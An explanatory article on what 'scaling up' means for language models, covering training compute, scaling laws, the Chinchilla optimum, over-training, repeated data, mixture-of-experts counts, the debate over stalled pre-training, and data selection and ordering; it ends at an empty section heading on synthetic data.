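# What "scaling up" means in AI

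## Training, compute and the scaling law

In artificial intelligence, "scaling up" means improving a system by increasing something that goes into it. The phrase mostly refers to large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues and can then answer questions, write code or operate a computer. People disagree, often without noticing, about what is being increased. Some mean the size of the model or the amount of text it learns from. Some mean the computing used to train the model or to produce each answer. Others also include better data, methods and surrounding software. A claim that scaling explains past progress, or that it will (or will not) lead to human-level AI, can be true under one of these meanings and false under another.

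GLM-5, which the Chinese developer Zhipu AI released in February 2026, scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, while the earlier GLM-4.7 scored 42. The developers' paper, *GLM-5* (2026), describes at least five changes that could explain the rise. The model is larger, with 744 billion parameters where the earlier GLM-4.5 had 355 billion. It trained for longer, on 28.5 trillion tokens of text selected with new filters. A different attention mechanism (the part of a model that relates each word to the words before it) reduced the computation needed to process long inputs. A rebuilt stage of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, gave the model practice on long tasks such as repairing software. The eight-point rise therefore doesn't show how much the extra size alone contributed. The baselines also differ, since the developers compare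 the size with GLM-4.5 and the score with GLM-4.7.

The developers held the model fixed in one comparison, which used BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Long searches fill the model's working text with old results, so the developers changed the surrounding software to blank out all results except those from the last five rounds. Accuracy rose from 55.3% to 62.0%. This isolates the effect of one lever, meaning anything a developer can increase or improve to get better results. Levers that act during training are harder to isolate at full size, because the comparison needs a second training run that costs about as much as the first.

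### Parameters, tokens, loss and FLOP

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. Text enters the function as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In one collection of web pages from 2020, 16.2 billion words came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

During training, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. The loss measures the model's error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token, averaged over many tokens and expressed in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, one tenth gives 2.30, and certainty gives zero. A model that gave equal probability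 to all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary of the same 2020 work would have a loss of about 10.8. Researchers normally quote the loss on text held back from training, so that memorising the training text does not lower it.

The amount of computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second, which many authors confusingly write as FLOPS.

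The standard estimate of training compute comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by some intermediate value and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, so the forward pass costs about 2N FLOP. Learning also needs a backward pass, which works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. It costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because the computer has to trace the effect of the intermediate values as well as that of the parameters. The total is 2N + 4N = 6N per token, and over the whole run

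C ≈ 6ND.

The formula leaves out the part of the attention mechanism that needs more compute as the text gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues could neglect it because their models read 1,024 tokens at a time. The omission matters little as long as the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token) is well above a twelfth of the text's length in tokens, or about 85 for their models. For a text of 200,000 tokens, the width would have to be well above 17,000. GLM-5 trained at roughly that length for only 50 billion of its 28.5 trillion tokens, so the error in its total compute is probably modest.

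Using the wrong parameter count for N causes a larger error. GLM-5 is a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through a small part of the network, so only 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters are active per token. The formula gives about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP with the active count and nearly nineteen times as much with the total count. Total parameters doubled from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5, but active parameters, which determine the compute, grew by a quarter, from 32 billion to 40 billion.

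For later sums it helps to have a round example. Take a reference model with 100 billion parameters, all of them active, and 2 trillion training tokens:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

A machine that performed 10^15 operations per second would need 38 years to train the reference model, so developers spread a training run over many thousands of chips. By early 2026 the biggest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP, more than eighty times as much as the reference model needs.

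Running the finished model requires only the forward pass, which takes 2N, or 2 × 10^11, FLOP per token. A single answer takes far less compute than the training run, but the total grows with use. Since 6ND divided by 2N is 3D, the total compute for use overtakes the compute for training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on, in this case 6 trillion.

### From raw text to a working system

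The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides the development of an AI system into stages, beginning with data collection and curation. At this stage, developers remove duplicates and harmful material, and decide which sources the model will learn from and in what proportions. These decisions and the order of the training material make up the data curriculum. Developers also choose the architecture and the number of parameters before the main training run starts.

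Pre-training, the stage that the formula 6ND describes, comes next. Over weeks or months, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge and varied collection of text. Developers can scale up this stage by running it for longer or by improving the training method so that it reaches the same loss with less compute. Some researchers convert such improvements into an equivalent amount of compute and speak of "effective compute". The later part of the run often has its own curriculum. In *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open family of models in unusual detail, general pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens is followed by 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on material such as mathematics and code, and then by 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents.

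Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training makes it usable. The model first learns to imitate good answers, and then reinforcement learning rewards it for outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as a correct sum or working code. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts about 45 billion tokens across all of Olmo 3's post-training, less than 1% of the pre-training figure.

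After that, the parameters normally stay fixed until the next update, but there are still two ways to improve the model's results. Developers can build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a working loop, so that it can search, run code, look at the result and try again. One example is the software that blanked out search results in GLM-5's BrowseComp test. Whoever runs the model can also increase inference compute by letting it generate a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make several attempts. In practice the two methods overlap, because a scaffold that keeps an agent working for longer also uses more inference compute.

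The small share of tokens used in post-training is a poor guide to how much it contributes. Bengio and colleagues judge that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, but that more computing in initial training still helps. They cite OpenAI's GPT-5, which beats the earlier GPT-4.5 on a range of tests although OpenAI likely trained it with less compute. The compute comparison rests on outside estimates, but if it holds, ranking the two models by training compute reverses their order on those tests.

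### What a scaling law is

Pre-training is the stage with the most regular relation between what goes in and what comes out. A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the results of many training runs in order to express that relation. Its general form is

L(X) = E + A / X^α

where L is the loss and X is the quantity that grows: parameters, tokens or training compute. A and α are constants that the researchers fit to the data. E is the irreducible loss. Language is not fully predictable, since many sentences could go on in several reasonable ways, and so even a perfect model would be wrong some of the time. Only the second term shrinks as X grows.

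Because X appears as a power, multiplying it by a fixed factor always multiplies the second term by a fixed factor. As an example with invented numbers, if E is 1.5 nats, the reducible part is currently 1.0, and α is about 0.3, then a tenfold increase in X halves the reducible part. Three successive tenfold increases lower the loss from 2.5 to 2.0, then 1.75, then 1.625. Each step requires ten times as much X as the one before and brings half the improvement, and the loss never falls below 1.5.

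Taking logarithms of the reducible part gives

log(L − E) = log A − α log X

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. On a chart with logarithmic axes, where each mark stands for a factor of ten (an order of magnitude, or OOM), the curve of diminishing returns therefore looks like steady progress. Both descriptions are correct, and a good deal of disagreement about whether scaling "is slowing down" comes from reading the same line on different axes. If someone plots L itself without first subtracting E, the line bends and flattens as the loss approaches E, but far above E the bend is too slight to see.

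Kaplan and colleagues worked in that upper region. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and obtained good fits with no irreducible term. They knew that the line had to flatten somewhere, but saw no sign of it. Their exponents are small: 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. Ten times the compute cuts it by about 11%, and their fit implies that halving it would take roughly a million times the compute. Each of these relations holds only while the other quantities are plentiful, so enlarging a model without adding text eventually stops helping. The shape of the network hardly mattered by comparison. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

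Others had noticed such regularities earlier, but this was the first systematic account for language models. It gave developers a reason to expect that a much larger training run would be worthwhile before they spent the money on it. In 2022, DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study revised the earlier advice on how to divide compute between model size and data.

The scaling law is an empirical fit. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes it as still unclear why loss falls as a power law. Without a theory, confidence in an extrapolation has to come from the range over which the fit has held. The reference model has 67 times the parameters of the largest model in the 2020 study and 87 times the data, so the original fit alone could not have guaranteed its loss.

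### Loss and usefulness

A scaling law of this kind predicts the average error, or loss, in guessing the next token. Users care whether the model can do a particular task, and the relation between loss and task performance is much less regular. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that on 18 of them (39%), performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate. The choice of text used to measure loss could even reverse which of two training collections looked better. The 39% figure comes from one set of models and tasks, so it may not hold for others, and Lourie and colleagues allow that better measurement techniques may remove some of the irregularity.

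There is also evidence that loss tracks ability closely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work in which models with the same pre-training loss had similar capabilities despite differences in size and architecture, as long as they had the same pre-training data. This is compatible with the irregular curves, because two models with equal loss can do equally well on a task even if nobody can predict how well a model with lower loss will do. The condition about data matters for the meaning of "scaling" because developers seldom keep their data the same from one model to the next.

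Task performance is hard to predict from loss partly because the loss is an average over all tokens. Few of the tokens in a large collection are relevant to arithmetic, for example, so a model can improve on those while the average barely changes. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a predictor that uses the losses on individual tokens instead of their average. Its error in forecasting scores on 66 tasks was 44% lower than that of a standard method. Task performance is therefore probably more predictable than it looks from the average loss alone, but it still has to be predicted separately. A straight line for loss is not enough to establish the "scaling hypothesis", the idea that scaling up the same methods will lead to general intelligence.

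### The levers side by side

The ways of scaling up also differ in when they cost money. A developer pays for a longer training run once, however many people use the model, whereas a longer chain of reasoning costs money every time. A larger model raises both costs, because each extra active parameter adds computation for every token in training and in use.

| Lever | What is increased | Who pays, and when | Usual unit |
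|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Parameters, total or active | The developer, once in training; whoever runs the model, at every use | Parameters (N) |
| Longer pre-training | Text that the model trains on | The developer, once in training | Tokens (D); with model size, FLOP |
| Data curriculum | Quality, mixture and ordering of the text | The developer, once, before and during training | No settled unit; often the change in score at equal compute |
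| Algorithms | Results obtained from each unit of computing | The developer, once, in research; later costs may fall | Factor of training compute saved |
| Reinforcement learning | Practice tasks, attempts and updates | The developer, once, after pre-training | FLOP, training steps or number of tasks |
| Inference compute | Reasoning or attempts per question | Whoever runs the model, at every use | Tokens, FLOP or dollars per answer |
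| Scaffold | Tools, memory and working loop | Whoever builds the software, once; whoever runs it, for any extra tokens at every use | No settled unit; score of the same model with and without it |

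## Bigger models, more data and longer runs

A developer with ten times as much training compute still has to decide how to spend it. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so the increase can go into ten times the parameters, ten times the text, or any mixture of the two that multiplies to ten. A scaling law with a single variable cannot compare these choices. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the DeepMind study known as "Chinchilla", used a law with two variables:

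L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

As before, N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the irreducible loss. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. Each term shrinks only when its own variable grows, so even a model of unlimited size would still have the full extra loss from limited data.

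Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law to more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use a tenfold increase in compute for 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or about one per parameter. To test the new advice, Hoffmann's team used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. Since the compute hardly changed, one can also count this improvement as a gain in method.

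The advice was sound, but the published coefficients were not. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a chart in the original paper and fitted the formula again. They noticed that the DeepMind coefficients implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the 20 that DeepMind had actually used. The DeepMind team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding had made matters worse, because a small change in an exponent matters a great deal when D is in the billions. The corrected version is

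L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and its optimum lies near 20 tokens per parameter.

### Three ways to spend ten times the compute

The reference model, with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, is almost exactly at that optimum. Its predicted loss is 1.8172 + 0.0720 + 0.0660, or 1.955 nats. Using ten times as many parameters would multiply the middle term by 10^−0.3478, or 0.449. Using ten times as many tokens would multiply the last term by 0.431. Multiplying both parameters and tokens by the square root of ten, about 3.16, would instead multiply the two terms by 0.670 and 0.656 respectively.

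| Use of the compute | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss | FLOP per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 20 | 1.955 | 2 × 10^11 |
| Ten times the parameters | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 2 | 1.916 | 2 × 10^12 |
| Ten times the tokens | 100 billion | 20 trillion | 200 | 1.918 | 2 × 10^11 |
| Both × 3.16 | 316 billion | 6.3 trillion | 20 | 1.909 | 6.3 × 10^11 |

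The balanced run comes out best. Its improvement is about 17% larger than the one from parameters alone and 24% larger than the one from tokens alone. These margins are only thousandths of a nat, but small differences in loss can matter. The same formula puts Gopher at 2.000 and Chinchilla at 1.974, a gap of 0.026 nats, and that gap went with seven points on MMLU. (The exchange rate between loss and test scores is not fixed, as Lourie and colleagues showed.)

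Near the optimum, the exact split makes little difference. Even the one that Kaplan and colleagues advised would give the reference model a loss of 1.910. Repeating that split does harm, because each tenfold increase in compute then divides the number of tokens per parameter by three. After a hundredfold increase in compute, the formula gives a loss of 1.878 if parameters and tokens grow in balance, 1.898 if only parameters grow and 1.901 if only tokens grow. With 2 trillion tokens, the loss could not fall below 1.883, however large the model.

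The three models also differ in ways that the loss does not measure. The model with a trillion parameters takes ten times as much compute per token to run as the reference model, while the one trained on 20 trillion tokens takes the same amount as the reference model. Two developers could both truthfully say they had scaled up tenfold when one had built the first of these models and the other had built the second.

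The third decimal place deserves very little weight. DeepMind's original, unrounded coefficients give 1.836 for ten times the tokens, 1.837 for the balanced run and 1.856 for ten times the parameters, which reverses the order of the first two. The reference model also lies far outside the data. It needs 400 times the largest compute budget, 3 × 10^21 FLOP, in the experiments where Hoffmann and colleagues held compute fixed and varied model size.

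Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much such extrapolations can vary. For four published sets of training runs, they looked for other coefficients that matched the data at least as well as those from the standard fitting procedure. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest run. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. This is partly because the standard procedure does not find the best fit. But in an artificial example, where they could prove that two fits were within 1% of the best possible, the estimates still differed by a factor of about 75.

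The rule of 20 tokens per parameter has held up better than the coefficients. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%. The optimum stayed near 20 under all three readings, which rules out that ambiguity as a source of error. But for runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues could only narrow the optimum to between 4 and 40.

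### Training past the optimum

Many developers deliberately depart from the optimum. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model (8 billion parameters) on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. The corrected formula shows why a developer would pay for this over-training.

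Suppose the target is a loss of 1.980. Training takes the least compute, 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, with a model of about 66 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens. A model with 20 billion parameters can reach the same loss with 10 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller model takes two and a half times as much compute to train, but less than a third as much for each token in use. Once users have put about 8 trillion tokens through it, it has used less compute in total, counting both training and use, than the larger model would have.

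The case for over-training is stronger when users ask for many attempts at each question, because a model half the size can make twice as many attempts on the same answering budget. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fixed budgets for both training and answering. They fitted formulas to 106 models and found that the best choice became a much smaller model trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained such models, which outperformed Chinchilla-style ones under the same answering budgets. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. They also counted a question as solved if any attempt was correct, a measure that is most useful where something can pick out the correct attempt.

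Over-training makes parameter counts a poor guide to scale. A developer's new model can be smaller than last year's and still have taken more compute to train.

### Longer runs on the same text

The Chinchilla formula assumes that every training token is new. When good text runs out, a developer can train for longer only by going over the same text again, and then "a longer run" no longer means "more data". Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out what the repeats are worth. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an equally large model that read 178 billion different tokens once. They proposed replacing D in the formula with an effective amount of data:

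D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of passes after the first, and R* a constant they estimated at about 15. Over four passes in total, a repeated token is worth on average about 91% of a new one, and over sixteen passes about 63%. D′ never exceeds 16 times U, however long the run. By this formula, ten passes over the reference model's 2 trillion tokens would count as 15.5 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, and the loss would be 1.920 instead of 1.918.

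Later experiments found that with enough passes over the same data, the loss on new text eventually rises, because the model fits the peculiarities of its training text at the expense of general patterns. The formula above doesn't capture this, since it allows extra passes to become worthless but never harmful. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty for this overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to R × N/U, so it grows faster in larger models.

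They tested the idea by training the model that each formula recommended for the same compute and 500 million unique tokens. Their own formula recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes over the data, while the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues recommended 950 million parameters and seven passes. The larger model did better, with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 17.7 against 19.3.

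Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, read the value of repeats directly from comparison runs on new text. A token in the second pass was worth between 87% and 102% of a new one at every training budget they tried. Averaged over all the repeats, the value fell to half after a number of passes that they put at

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

where D includes the repeats. That comes to four or five passes for models near the Chinchilla optimum, and about ten for models with 300 training tokens per parameter.

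Over ten passes, the reference model would train on 200 tokens per parameter. Its threshold would therefore be 9.6 passes, and repeated tokens would be worth about half as much as new ones. The run would then be equivalent to training on 11 trillion new tokens, with a predicted loss of 1.925. The improvement would be about four-fifths of what entirely new text would bring, although the largest model used for the estimate had only 361 million parameters.

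Chai and Xiong also found a point beyond which more compute stops helping. With 500 million unique tokens, their fitted curves reached the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes over the text. Within the range they studied, making the model larger or the run longer than this increased the loss. Going over one portion of the text several times before moving to the next gave much worse results than spreading the repeats across the run.

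Changes in training method can raise this limit. Weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero during training, discourages overfitting. When Lovelace and colleagues used ten times the standard amount, the penalty fell by about 70%. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found that the best setting was 30 times the standard one, and they lowered the loss further by combining several separately trained models. The benefit of a longer run on the same text therefore depends partly on the training method.

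### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model such as GLM-5 has two sizes, its active parameter count and its total parameter count. The active count is the N in 6ND, while the total determines how much memory the model needs. Neither count is clearly the right N for the term A/N^α, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted that term to dense models, in which every parameter is active for every token.

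Whether the formula counts active or total parameters matters a good deal. For GLM-5, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.941 with the 40 billion active parameters and 1.878 with all 744 billion. This difference of 0.063 nats is larger than the reference model's gain from ten times the compute. GLM-5 was trained on 712 tokens per active parameter, which would be heavy over-training by the Chinchilla rule, but only 38 per total parameter, less than twice the recommended number.

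There is no settled conversion between the two counts. Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI training hardware, offers a rough one in the discussion of *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*. He suggests that if one parameter in 32 is active, the optimum might be 240 tokens per active parameter, six times the ratio he assumes for a dense model. He also estimates that this sparsity makes a given amount of compute about twice as effective. His examples are the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, which have 37 and 30 billion active parameters and each took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train.

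### Did pre-training scaling stall?

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people took its lukewarm reception as a sign that scaling up pre-training had stopped working. The philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks it has at least slumped, distinguishes three claims that people in this dispute tend to conflate. The first is that loss keeps falling with compute as the scaling law predicts. The second is that developers keep increasing the pre-training compute of their frontier models as fast as they used to. The third is that each tenfold increase in compute brings as much practical benefit as the last. Ord accepts that the first may well be true, but he thinks that yearly growth in pre-training compute has fallen from more than tenfold to less than threefold, and that the benefit of each tenfold increase has fallen too.

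Outsiders can hardly test the law on frontier models, because developers rarely publish comparable losses. An OpenAI speaker quoted in *GPT 4.5* names predictable test loss as a defining feature of the GPT series, but the speaker is an interested party and gives no figures. There is even less evidence for GPT-5 and Grok 4. Still, nothing in the public record contradicts the law, and it never implied dramatic gains. By the corrected formula, a well-balanced tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, and a hundredfold increase removes a little over half.

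OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, but the research organisation Epoch AI has made estimates from indirect evidence. It estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40% of its peak, the total is between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Nesov's estimate is 3 × 10^26, or twice that if OpenAI used a less precise number format that the chips process faster. He puts the original GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, so the increase was between sixfold and thirtyfold. That is consistent with OpenAI's convention, also quoted in *GPT 4.5*, that each whole GPT number stands for a hundredfold increase, which would make a half-number step tenfold.

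GPT-5 broke the pattern by using less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI gained more from extra post-training on a smaller model than it would have from another huge pre-training run, and that it didn't have time to do both because of competition. The comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5.

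Epoch AI puts the cost of training xAI's Grok 4 at around $500 million. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a claim that xAI had completed a training run of 10^27 FLOP, but calls it dubious and cites other estimates closer to 10^26.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 2 × 10^25 | Nesov's estimate |
| GPT-4.5 | 1.2–5.7 × 10^26 | Undisclosed; calculated from Epoch AI's range for chips and days |
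| GPT-5 | Probably less than GPT-4.5 | Undisclosed; Epoch AI's judgement |
| Claude Opus 4 | About 1.5 × 10^26 | Undisclosed; Epoch AI labels its estimate "Speculative" |
| Grok 4 | Perhaps 10^26 to 10^27 | Undisclosed; conflicting estimates for xAI's largest run, in Transformer |
| GLM-5 (2026) | About 6.8 × 10^24 | Calculated from published active parameters and tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Unknown | OpenAI has published no figure |

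Ord is right that growth in training compute slowed for state-of-the-art models, but his claim does not hold for the largest training runs. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, according to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. The largest models were often not the best ones, and the compute used to train them kept growing about fivefold a year over the same period.

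A limited supply of chips also contributed to the slowdown among leading models. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them. OpenAI also needed its chips to serve users and run experiments. Training a model with a hundred times GPT-4's compute in about the same time would take some 800,000 H100s.

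Ord and Nesov differ most on the value of each tenfold increase. Ord points out that OpenAI barely promoted GPT-4.5 and soon withdrew it. You believes OpenAI judged it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Grok 4, which according to Transformer used more pre-training data than any earlier model, was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

Nesov replies that people expected too much of GPT-4.5 because they overestimated the increase in compute. GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The increase from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was closer to tenfold. Nesov expects the chips for the next hundredfold increase to arrive only between 2028 and 2030.

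His arithmetic weakens the GPT-4.5 example considerably, but it doesn't establish that a tenfold increase in compute helps as much as it used to. Establishing that would require two models that differ only in pre-training compute, and none of these pairs qualifies. GPT-4.5 came two years after GPT-4. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow assumes that methods became four times as efficient each year. Over two years that is a sixteenfold gain, which is more than the likely increase in compute. GPT-5 and Grok 4 also differ from their rivals in post-training.

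Nesov suggests comparing GPT-4.5 with DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 instead, because their methods are closer in date. After adjusting for sparsity and over-training, he estimates GPT-4.5's compute advantage at 70 to 140 times. Kimi K2 is the cleaner comparison because DeepSeek-R1, unlike GPT-4.5, has had extra training in reasoning.

Ord attributes the slump partly to developers being unable to serve very large models at a reasonable price. This part of his argument doesn't depend on benchmark results. When a tenfold increase in training compute goes partly into model size, every answer becomes more expensive to produce, so the increase can lower the loss as much as predicted and still be worth less to the company that paid for it.

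The models of 2026 have not settled the matter. In 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but nobody outside OpenAI can check that prediction without a figure for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI lists Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 if the trend continued, while You expected no new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. GLM-5's developers published the numbers needed to estimate its training compute, which was about a third of Nesov's estimate for GPT-4.

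If each tenfold increase does bring less improvement than it once did, Ord suspects that the quality of the text is part of the reason. Developers may already have used nearly all the books, so that further growth adds mostly weaker material such as forum comments. The Chinchilla formula can't account for this change, because D counts all tokens equally, whether they come from a textbook or a forum.

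## Choosing and ordering the training data

When one of two models is more capable, despite both having the same size and number of training tokens, people often attribute the difference to "better data". That phrase covers four separate changes. A developer can collect more text, select it more strictly, change the mix of web pages, code, mathematics and other material, or present the same text in a different order. New data sets usually combine several of these changes, so researchers can attribute an improvement to one of them only by holding the others fixed.

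| Change | What differs between the two runs | What a fair test holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| More text | Number of different tokens | Sources, selection rule and proportions |
| Cleaner selection | Which documents pass the filter | Number of tokens and proportions |
| Different mixture | Share of each kind of text | Number of tokens and the filter for each kind |
| Different order | When the model sees each document | The exact set of documents |

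### How developers select and mix text

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, describe how public text collections changed over six years. OpenWebText, from 2019, holds web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. After its makers removed duplicates and low-quality pages, about 9 billion tokens remained. Ultra-FineWeb, from 2025, is far larger because it draws on scrapes of the whole internet, and its makers used a trained classifier to select pages.

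A quality classifier is a small model that scores each document. Developers typically train it on examples of wanted and unwanted text, run it over the full collection, and keep the documents that score above some threshold. Ultra-FineWeb's classifier predicts which text will improve a model. A stricter threshold gives cleaner text but less of it, so a long training run has to repeat the remaining documents.

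Developers can first search for a good data mixture on a small scale. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes this method for an open model with 7.39 billion parameters from the Zhongguancun Academy in China. The team trained a proxy model with 0.3 billion parameters on about 30 billion tokens, then adjusted the proportions based on its loss and its results in knowledge, code and mathematics. By the 6ND formula, one such proxy run takes 5.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 1/3,400 of the compute used for the full model's general pre-training. The method saves compute only if the mixture that suits the proxy also suits a model 25 times its size.

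The mixture can also change during the run. ZGCM-1 was trained on 0.99 trillion tokens in a first stage and 3.2 trillion in a second. The second stage had larger shares of code and mathematics, plus a separate body of reasoning material. In mid-training, the next phase, the team drew about 600 billion tokens from a deduplicated pool of 2.86 trillion, with more worked reasoning, instructions and records of agents using tools. They also lengthened the texts in steps, from 16,000 to 256,000 tokens. Some developers call a late phase of high-quality data "annealing", especially when they also lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) towards zero.

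Mid-training changes both the mixture and the order of the data, so a gain from it doesn't show that putting the good material late helped. Testing that would require training a second model on the same documents, with the late material spread evenly through the run.

### What the order contributes

"Curriculum learning" is a narrower term than "data curriculum". It means ordering training examples by difficulty, usually from easiest to hardest. The idea comes from schooling, and results for language models have been mixed.

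*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) trained seven models with half a billion parameters each on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, one in random order and six sorted by different measures of difficulty. With most measures, the sorted runs learned faster early on. By the end, their benchmark scores were level with the random run or slightly above it, so a developer who intends to finish the run gains little from sorting. Sorting by perplexity (how poorly a model predicts the text) helped at first but hurt later, possibly because the text that is hardest to predict includes a lot of noise.

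The effect of ordering also seems to depend on model size. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three linguistic orderings in Pythia, a family of research models. In the smaller models, training was noisier and less stable with random order, but the differences narrowed as the models grew. One flaw, which is hard to avoid, is that the comparison cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of subject matter. Pythia's training collection combines many kinds of source, so sorting it by linguistic difficulty also changes when each kind appears in training.

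In *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025) suspected that the usual measures of difficulty capture what is difficult for people. *Beyond Shallow Heuristics* (2025) lists several of these measures, including text length and word rarity. Schoenegger's team instead sorted examples by training influence, an estimate of how much each example affects the model's output. Their models beat those trained in random order by more than 10 percentage points on benchmarks. That is a far larger gain than the other studies found, but the models were pre-trained on limited data, and estimating the influence of every document in a collection of trillions of tokens would add considerable computation.

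The ZGCM-1 team tried ordering on a much larger scale, throughout the first 0.99 trillion tokens. They sorted general text from simple to complex vocabulary and discarded the most complex documents, which were usually garbled. They interleaved code and mathematics separately, because vocabulary is a poor guide to the difficulty of a program or a proof. In a trial with a 7-billion-parameter model, this schedule lowered the loss on mathematics from 0.97 to 0.94 bits per byte of text but raised the loss on general text by 0.03 to 0.09. The loss on code fell from 1.99 to 0.81, but the team warns that the two code measurements were not matched, so they indicate only the direction of the change. The team dropped the sorting after the first stage.

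### Synthetic data and distillation

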